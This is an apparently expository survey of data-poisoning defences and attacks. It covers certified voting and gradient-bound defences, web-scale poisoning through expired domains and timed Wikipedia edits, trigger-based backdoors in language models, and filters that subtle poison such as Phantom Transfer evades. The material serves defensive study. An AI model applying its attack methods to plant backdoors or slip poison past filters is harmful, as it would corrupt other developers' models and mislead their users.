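Models trained on just 20 of MNIST's handwritten digits each are right about half the time, and together they reach 93% accuracy. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are much harder to learn from a few examples. An ordinary network trained on all of them gets over 90% right, so the guarantee lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Training takes less time than the number of models suggests, because each one uses so little data. On one graphics processor, all 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes to train, and all 3,000 MNIST models took about 13.5 hours.

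*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that every defence faces a similar limit. If accurate predictions require n clean examples, a defence trained on N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisons. Partition voting comes within a constant factor of this limit, since a defender can split the data into N/n parts of n examples each and withstand up to half as many poisons as there are parts. If the conjecture is right, better voting schemes can improve certificates only by a constant factor, so much larger certificates will require models that learn from fewer examples.

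### Bagging and finite aggregation

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a guarantee for bagging, a method from 1996 that trains each model on a random sample of the data. If the attacker alters r of n training examples and each sample contains m examples, drawn with replacement, the share of samples without any poison is

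(1 − r/n)^m

With 60,000 MNIST images, 100 alterations and samples of 100 images, about 85% of the samples contain no altered image. At worst, every model trained on the other 15% switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, so the prediction cannot change if the winner led by more than about 31 percentage points. With 1,000 models, the certificate covered 91.1% of the test images at 100 alterations.

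Altering a training example counts as one change here instead of two. Nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so Jia and colleagues estimated the vote shares from their 1,000 models. As a result, they have only 99.9% confidence that the certificates for all 10,000 test images are correct. If a service keeps answering new queries, the chance that it has issued at least one false certificate keeps growing.

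Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, use each training example in several models without assigning examples at random. Their method splits the data into kd pieces and trains kd models on d pieces each. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data, and one poisoned example still affects only 1/k of the models. The guarantee improves because the method checks how the affected models already vote, and an attacker gains nothing by corrupting a model that already votes for the runner-up.

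Suppose k is 50 and d is 16, which makes 800 models, and suppose that of the 16 models trained on a certain piece, ten vote for the winner and six for the runner-up. A poison in that piece can switch ten votes, which closes the gap by 20 votes out of 800, or 2.5 percentage points. With partition voting over 50 models, the defender has to assume that each poison closes the gap by 4 points. The certificate must still hold if the attacker chooses the most damaging pieces. Increasing d strengthens the certificate without reducing accuracy, but the defender has to train d times as many models.

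These certificates treat every test input separately, as if the attacker could choose new poison for each one. An attacker might be able to change either of two answers but not both. Neither answer is then certified, even though one of them must stay unchanged. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore calculates how many answers one poisoned training set can change at once. The difference is small when there is little poison. For a single poison on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that this kind of calculation raised the guaranteed accuracy of partition voting from 67.9% to 68.8%.

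### Certificates for flipped labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, defend against attackers who can change only labels, by adding label noise on purpose. Imagine flipping each training label with probability q, training a classifier on the result, and repeating this for every possible pattern of flips. The final answer is the one that most classifiers give, weighted by the probability of each pattern. A few flips by an attacker barely change the mixture of noisy training sets, so a clear majority survives. With two classes, an answer with a share p of the vote withstands

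ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q)))

flips, rounded down. For q = 30% and p = 99%, that is four. To withstand 100 flips, the share of dissenting classifiers has to be below about 10⁻³⁰, and no realistic number of trained classifiers could establish that.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so a standard probability bound limits how often random label flips would change the answer. The method doesn't require training an ensemble, but it needs good features that the attacker's labels have not influenced. For MNIST-1-7, these came from a network trained on the other eight digits, and the method reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 94.5%. On Dogfish, 23 or fewer flips could change an undefended model's answer for over 99% of test images. The certificate covered 81.3% of the images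 against up to 23 flips.

Levine and Feizi also have a version that defends against flipped labels. It learns features from all the images without using their labels, then splits only the labels among the models. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10.

| Method | What the attacker can do | Test images covered | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting | add or remove examples | 46% at 10 changes | 50 |
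| Finite aggregation | add or remove examples | 50% at 10 changes | 1,600 |
| Bagging | add, remove or alter examples | under 40% at 10 changes | 1,000 |
| Label noise | flip labels | 50% at 175 flips | no ensemble |
| Partition voting on labels only | flip labels | 50% at 392 flips | 1,000 |

At the speed Levine and Feizi reported, training 1,600 models would take about 40 hours on one graphics processor, which is a long time for a gain of four percentage points. The certificates for labels are much larger because all the models can share features learned from the whole set of images. The last method also kept 89% accuracy on clean data. A developer can use the label certificates when only the labels come from strangers, as in many crowdsourcing jobs.

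### Following the training run

Voting requires the developer to replace one model with many. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) instead certify a single network trained in the ordinary way on all the data. After each training step, they compute an interval that contains the possible values of each parameter.

Suppose a step averages the gradients of 100 examples and multiplies the average by a learning rate of 0.1. The attacker can alter two of the examples, and neither alteration can change the gradient for a certain parameter by more than 5. After the first step, the parameter lies within

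0.1 × (2 × 5)/100 = 0.01

of its clean value. In the next step, even the clean examples have uncertain gradients, because these depend on the parameters, so the interval widens. After the last step, the defender checks whether every model within the intervals gives the same answer.

The extra computation is typically less than a factor of two, but the intervals can become too wide to prove anything. One reason is that the method assumes the worst pair of altered examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker must choose one pair for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or few passes through the data to get useful guarantees. The guarantees also apply only to one starting point, one data order and fixed training settings.

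Exact certification removes the excess width of approximate bounds but has so far worked only for very small models. The experiments in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* used a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On a set of 100 points in two interlocking half-moons, the solver could find the worst attack and prove it was the worst within an hour only for up to five flipped labels. There are already 1.2 billion ways to flip six. When the solver ran out of time, it still returned a valid but inexact bound. Earlier methods based on intervals or similar approximations could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% on these datasets, so exact certification can show how much they underestimate a model's robustness.

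### Certificates for generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each step resembles a classification with tens of thousands of possible answers. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have an ensemble vote on each token and continue the text from the winning token. A certificate for the fifth token assumes that the first four stay the same, so the least protected token limits the protection of the whole passage.

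A stability certificate guarantees that no token changes, while a validity certificate guarantees that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models are choosing the next word of a cleaning tip, and 12 vote for "water", six for "vinegar" and two for "ammonia". Four poisoned examples can make "vinegar" win, but "ammonia" needs six. A certificate against a specific harmful answer can therefore cover more poisoned examples than one against any change.

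Their largest test covered calls to software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and used each part to fine-tune a separate copy of a billion-parameter language model. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test case, they report that an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training data, to change the call to another valid one. Running all 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble up to six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to at least 163 poisoned examples.

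The 0.5% may be too high, because the formula printed in the paper gives the harmful answer's final vote count without subtracting the votes it already has. If 300 models choose one tool and 200 another, 51 poisons can make the second tool win, but the formula gives 250. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the real protection could be much weaker wherever the models disagreed.

The stability results, which use Levine and Feizi's certificate, do not have this problem. Ghitu and Wicker split data on human preferences between answers into 20 parts and used it to train three models of one to four billion parameters. The first token withstood one poison in 86% to 95% of test cases, and nine poisons in 10% to 46%. On average, only about the first six tokens withstood a single poison.

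They also tested a real backdoor attack, which poisoned 10% of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. They measured the attack's success as the increase in such mentions over a model trained on clean data. In the three worst of 12 combinations of model and subject, voting reduced this increase from 40–49% to below 6%.

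The certificate cannot explain this improvement, because ten well-placed poisons are enough to corrupt half of 20 models, and 10% of the data is far more than ten examples. Shorter training may account for part of the improvement. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each voting model for 250, so the voting models may have learned the trigger less well. A single model trained for 250 steps would have been a useful comparison.

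### Attackers who adjust while data arrive

A voting certificate compares two complete training sets, so the order in which the attacker chose the poisoned examples does not matter. An attacker who watches the model and adapts each new example still produces one of the poisoned sets the certificate covers. The exact method also accounts for attackers who watch the parameters change during training.

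This argument assumes that the attacker does not influence the honest examples. In a system that learns from user feedback, a poisoned answer may change what honest users click on next, so the final training set can differ from the clean one by far more than the examples the attacker poisoned. Bose and colleagues computed limits for models that learn from a stream of feedback. These limits address part of the problem but do not guarantee individual answers.

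Poison can also accumulate if a defender keeps all old data. By the tenth week, an attacker who adds one poisoned example a week has exceeded a certificate that covers up to nine. Discarding old data prevents this, but leaves fewer examples for each model.

### What a certificate does not cover

A voting certificate shows that limited poisoning could not have changed an answer, but the answer may still be wrong. It also does not help if the vote is close or if the attacker poisons more data than the defender assumed, and the defender can only estimate that amount. The guarantee assumes that the attacker does not control anything the models share, such as a pretrained network or the training code. Ghitu and Wicker, for example, certify only the fine-tuning data and take the original language model as given.

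Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the threats that remain open. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), however, voting protects against backdoors if the trigger alone would not fool models trained without poison. The certificate shows that these clean models would have given the same answer to the same input, including any trigger, but they might have answered differently without the trigger. For instance, a sticker that covers most of a stop sign could fool a clean model too.

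### Combining filters with voting

Filtering the whole dataset before splitting it can break the proof. If the filter computes its averages from all the data, adding one poisoned example can change the scores of many clean ones. Some of these may cross the filter's threshold, and if they belong to different parts, the poison affects several models instead of one. Levine and Feizi avoided a similar problem in their experiments. The standard training code scaled every image by constants computed from the entire training set, so they recalculated the constants within each part.

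The proof still holds if the filter tests each example separately, using statistics and a threshold fixed in advance from trusted data. Adding a poison then changes at most one example in the filtered set. If the filter instead drops a fixed percentage of examples, adding one can also change whether a clean example is kept. The filtered set can then differ by two examples, so a certificate for ten poisons covers only five. For any filter, the proof holds if the defender divides the certificate by m, where m is the most examples in the filtered set that one added example can change.

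A defender without trusted data can filter each part separately, as long as the filter always gives the same result for the same part. The filtering then counts as a step in training that part's model, so the original certificate still holds. But each part may be too small for reliable statistics. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 50 parts leaves about 100 images per class in each part, and splitting MNIST into 1,200 parts leaves about five.

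Neither arrangement raises the number of poisons that the formula allows, since the formula already assumes that a single poison can take over a model. A filter can still keep crude poison from counting toward that number. If an attacker adds 1,000 crude examples and a fixed filter removes all but four, a vote of 31 to 19 remains safe. The filter also removes some clean examples, and if this makes the models less accurate, the votes will be closer and the certificates smaller.

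## Training data for language models, 2023 to 2026

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection, mostly web pages. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of example requests and answers, which may come from contractors, users or other models. Nobody can read a whole pretraining collection, so developers rely on automatic filters that need little computation. They designed most of these filters to remove junk rather than to stop attackers.

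### From web page to training set

A crawler downloads web pages, and another program extracts their plain text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes the usual next steps in DCLM-Baseline, an open training corpus. Simple rules remove pages that look uninformative, such as very repetitive ones. The developer then removes duplicates, and a small, fast classifier scores the remaining documents for quality. Researchers have proposed additional filters against poisoned data, some for fine-tuning data.

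| Filter | What it measures | Poison it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate removal | how closely a document matches another one | many copies of one text |
| Word statistics | how much more often a word occurs than in a reference collection | rare trigger words |
| Perplexity | how badly a language model predicts the text | gibberish |
| Embedding outliers | distance from other documents, once a neural network has turned each into a list of numbers | text with an unusual subject or form |
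| Classifier or AI judge | resemblance to good or bad text | spam and openly harmful text |

To compute perplexity, a language model reads a text of L tokens and records the probability p it gave each token before seeing it. The perplexity is

exp(−(1/L) Σ ln p)

If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. Long strings of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 typically have a perplexity of 200,000 or more, so a perplexity filter finds gibberish easily.

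Filters like these can stop crude attacks. The poison in *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of backdoors planted during pretraining, was not designed to evade filters, and an off-the-shelf classifier marked all of it as low quality. Poison that reads like normal text is harder to remove. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three published collections of poison through common filters, along with clean text of the same kind. The share of poison that survived was always within 6.4 percentage points of the share of clean text that did, and one kind of poison survived some pipelines more often than its clean counterpart. A perplexity filter removed a few reviews that contained a rare trigger word, but published pipelines leave this filter out.

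### Buying and editing parts of the web

Many studies of poisoning assume that the attacker can get examples into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to do this with large public datasets.

Some image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the images from the original sites. When a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to later users. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

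In a test on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. The attacker needed no control over the captions.

The other method exploits the regular snapshots of Wikipedia that many developers train on. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. The snapshot program visited articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about 30 minutes, when it would reach an article. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in the English edition and a median of 8.2% in other languages. Bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

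The proposed defences do not depend on what poisoned data looks like. For image lists, the publisher can add a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Publishers have since added hashes to six datasets, although three released after the paper first appeared had none. Checking the hashes stops every substituted image but also rejects images changed harmlessly, such as those a site has resized. Of 2.9 million images still online from an older dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62%. Hashes also cannot help if an image was already poisoned when the publisher listed it.

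Wikipedia could hold back each snapshot for a day and apply corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a delay of five minutes.

### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

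The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. An earlier study had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1%, which would have been about 260 million tokens for this model.

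The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether the training set contained 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

These experiments show how little poison a model needs to learn a simple backdoor, but they did not include a filter. The pretraining poison contained long stretches of random tokens, which a perplexity filter would probably have caught. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

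### Why rarity hurts filters

Suppose a collection of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones. A filter catches every poisoned document and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It then drops about 100,000 good documents along with the 250 bad ones, so the poison makes up only

250 / 100,250 ≈ 0.25%

of what it drops. If a person spent one minute on each flagged document, checking them all would take about 1,670 hours. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only one clean document in 40,000.

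Losing clean text to false alarms may not matter much in pretraining. DCLM-Baseline's classifier passes only 11.2% of English pages from the raw crawl, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild*, so developers already discard far more than 1%. False alarms matter more if the developer wants to know whether an attack took place, or if the flagged text includes most of the material on a rare subject.

A filter that misses some poison can still help. If it catches 90% of the 250 documents, 25 remain, fewer than the 100 that failed in the tests by Souly and colleagues. The attacker would have to plant 2,500 documents to get 250 through. But an attacker who first tests documents on public filters, as Graf and colleagues assume, can discard the ones that are caught and plant only the rest.

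Filters that look for a pattern shared by the poisoned examples are also weaker when those examples are rare. If 250 of 10 million documents were poisoned, Tran and colleagues' guarantee for spectral signatures, one such filter, would require the poisoned and clean averages to be about 490 standard deviations apart, compared with 24 if 1% were poisoned.

### Filters on crowdsourced fine-tuning data

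Fine-tuning sets are small enough for slower filters, and poisoned examples can make up a larger share of them. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attacker who contributes examples to make the model reveal other contributors' questions. In one test with 50 poisoned examples, the attacker could recover 8.8% of the training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

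They then mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried three detectors of unusual text and an AI judge. They measured the results by the F1 score, computed from precision P (the poisoned share of what a filter flags) and recall R (the share of the poison it flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best detector caught 38.8% of the poison (recall), and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (precision), which gives an F1 score of 0.378. Five of the ten combinations of detector and text (requests, answers or both) found no poison. The AI judge flagged about 4% of the poison.

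Furukawa and Oprea do not describe tuning their attack to these filters, so an adaptive attacker might do even better. But a simpler filter that counts repeated requests might have worked, because the published scores imply that the poisoned examples contained only about five distinct requests. An attacker could respond by varying the wording.

Fewer requests also leaked word for word when the researchers trained models to produce only the answers, not the requests, but poisoning still increased the leakage in most cases.

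### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked whether a defender who knows about an attack can filter out the poisoned data. Their poisoned examples look like short, ordinary answers to everyday requests. A model trained on them tends to name a subject the attacker chose, such as the United Kingdom, when someone asks for its favourite.

They tested 11 defences, including the random removal of 10% of the data. Some filters had a "basic" version, for a defender who suspects poisoning but does not know the method or the subject, and an "oracle" version, for a defender who knows both. The basic word filter compared word frequencies with those in ordinary training data, while the oracle version compared them with those in clean answers produced in the same way as the poisoned ones. The basic AI judge looked for suspicious themes, and the oracle judge received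 a full description of the attack.

None of these word filters and judges caught more than 6% of the poison. They had worked on simpler attacks, and the basic word filter and basic judge had each caught every example of a backdoor with an odd trigger word. This table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target subject after training on data filtered by each defence. The rate was close to zero after training on clean data.

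| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, oracle | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| AI judge, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| AI judge, oracle | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
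| Another model rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so a difference of ten points may be due to chance. For this model, rewriting more than halved the effect for three of the four subjects, although Draganov and colleagues describe its benefit as marginal. Rewriting helped the larger GPT-4.1 less.

The attack was adapted to the AI judge, because the researchers had already used a similar judge to remove suspicious examples from the poison. The test was unusually hard for the other filters because every example in the main datasets was poisoned, whereas spectral signatures and similar methods look for a minority that differs from the rest. No filter could have separated good examples from bad in these datasets, so the defender would have done better to reject the source.

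The attack's effect also depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, unlike that of the backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples. Someone who can add only a few hundred examples to a large dataset may therefore achieve little with this method. The results matter most to developers who take a whole dataset from one supplier or train on another model's answers.

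Checks on the finished model sometimes worked better than filters. When the researchers asked models directly about their preferences, an AI judge flagged a problem in every test of the standard attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### GradSentry

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, filter fine-tuning data by its gradients. SEVER, the gradient filter from 2018, compares examples with one another, but GradSentry gives each example a score of its own. It takes the gradient of the model's last layer, a large table of numbers, and splits it into 16 main directions with strengths σ₁ to σ₁₆. It converts these strengths into shares, p = σ/Σσ, and computes the entropy

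−Σ p ln p / ln 16

The score is 0 if the whole gradient lies along one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. An even spread over four directions gives 0.5. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples usually score higher, and they suggest this is because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and response from each one. GradSentry places its threshold in the dip between the low and high scores, or at 0.7 if it finds no clear dip.

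GradSentry caught every poisoned example in 16 tests, which covered four backdoor attacks on each of four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the data poisoned. None of the attacks worked after filtering. On WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, 42% to 46% of the examples GradSentry dropped were clean, but the model's accuracy hardly changed.

Two earlier filters, CUBE and GraCeFul, also stopped the attacks almost completely. Both divide the examples into clusters, which can fail when the data contains no poison. The table shows how much of a completely clean dataset each filter kept.

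| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 79.5% | 52.5% | 89.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 66.2% | 95.7% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 56.8% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| NQ | 91.2% | 91.7% | 99.4% |

GraCeFul discarded nearly half of WebQA, and CUBE discarded 43% of CoQA. A developer who tested these filters only on poisoned data could easily miss these losses. Even at its best false-alarm rate, 0.06%, GradSentry would wrongly flag 6,000 clean documents in a collection of 10 million that contained 250 poisoned ones. Zhao and colleagues have not tested GradSentry on pretraining data.

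The GradSentry paper tests an attacker who knows how the filter works and adds ordinary content to the poisoned examples to hide their unusual gradients. The filter still caught all the poisoned examples. But this attacker lowered the score only indirectly. The paper acknowledges that an attacker might search for poison with a low score, but leaves this to future work. All the attacks it tests also made the model add a malicious link to its answers, so the results provide little evidence of how well the filter would catch poison with ordinary-looking answers, such as that of Phantom Transfer.

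### When clean data strengthens poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poison rather than dilute it. They trained a model on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers, all written in response to requests that contained the same name. The lists contained no German words, but they were meant to make the model answer in German whenever it saw that name. Training on these lists alone did not have this effect. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise.

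Longer training on the poison alone did not produce this effect, and 20 times as much poison without clean data produced German answers at most 4% of the time. The researchers found similar effects in other settings. An image classifier gave the attacker's label to 9.8% of test digits with a trigger before the researchers added clean digits, and to 60.5% afterwards. Another model gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers 6.7% of the time after training on poison alone and 15.7% after training on a mixture of poison and clean data.

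Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task (continuing a list) with the trigger (the name). The model can link the new behaviour to either one, and tends to link it to the task, which does not occur in ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, so the model links the behaviour to the name instead. In a simple regression model, the strength of the effect is

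1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two kinds are. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples have a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 similar clean ones. The formula does not explain every result, since enough poison worked without clean data in one of the two language models they tested.

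Clean data had little effect on the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, but it weakened the main attack in Phantom Transfer, which had no trigger. The effect in the number experiment also depended on a trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They used small models and did not test pretraining or any defence.

A developer who checks a supplier's data by training a small model on it alone may miss a backdoor that forms when the data is mixed with other data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing marks that identify a source, such as distinctive templates, before mixing, but they have not tested this. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) likewise showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

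### Junk text for crawlers

There is little evidence of skilled attacks on training data outside the laboratory. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought expired domains to poison two of the image datasets. They found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

Activists have been more open about their attempts to poison training data. In July 2026, TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* described a font that lets website owners give crawlers gibberish in place of their own text. The method is crude, and ordinary quality filters should remove most of the gibberish.

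Members of a Reddit community write false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the community had 46,000 followers by August, and its posts imitate the personal stories that AI developers value. In June, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) traces the error partly to this community. The tool was summarising search results, so the incident is not evidence of poisoned training data.

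Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to an endless supply of faulty computer code. Owners can hide these links in their pages so that crawlers collect the code. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project's organisers want to damage AI systems because they consider them a threat to humanity. It was unclear how many sites would take part, or whether AI companies could easily remove the code.

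*Anti-AI in the Wild* found that 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored high enough to pass DCLM-Baseline's quality classifier, almost four times the share for real English pages. Even an unsophisticated attacker can get text past the filter, since code with a logic error can look just like correct code. Text that passes will not necessarily damage a model, however. The 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. A mixture of unrelated bugs has no such shared pattern and would probably need to make up a much larger share of the training data to do noticeable harm.
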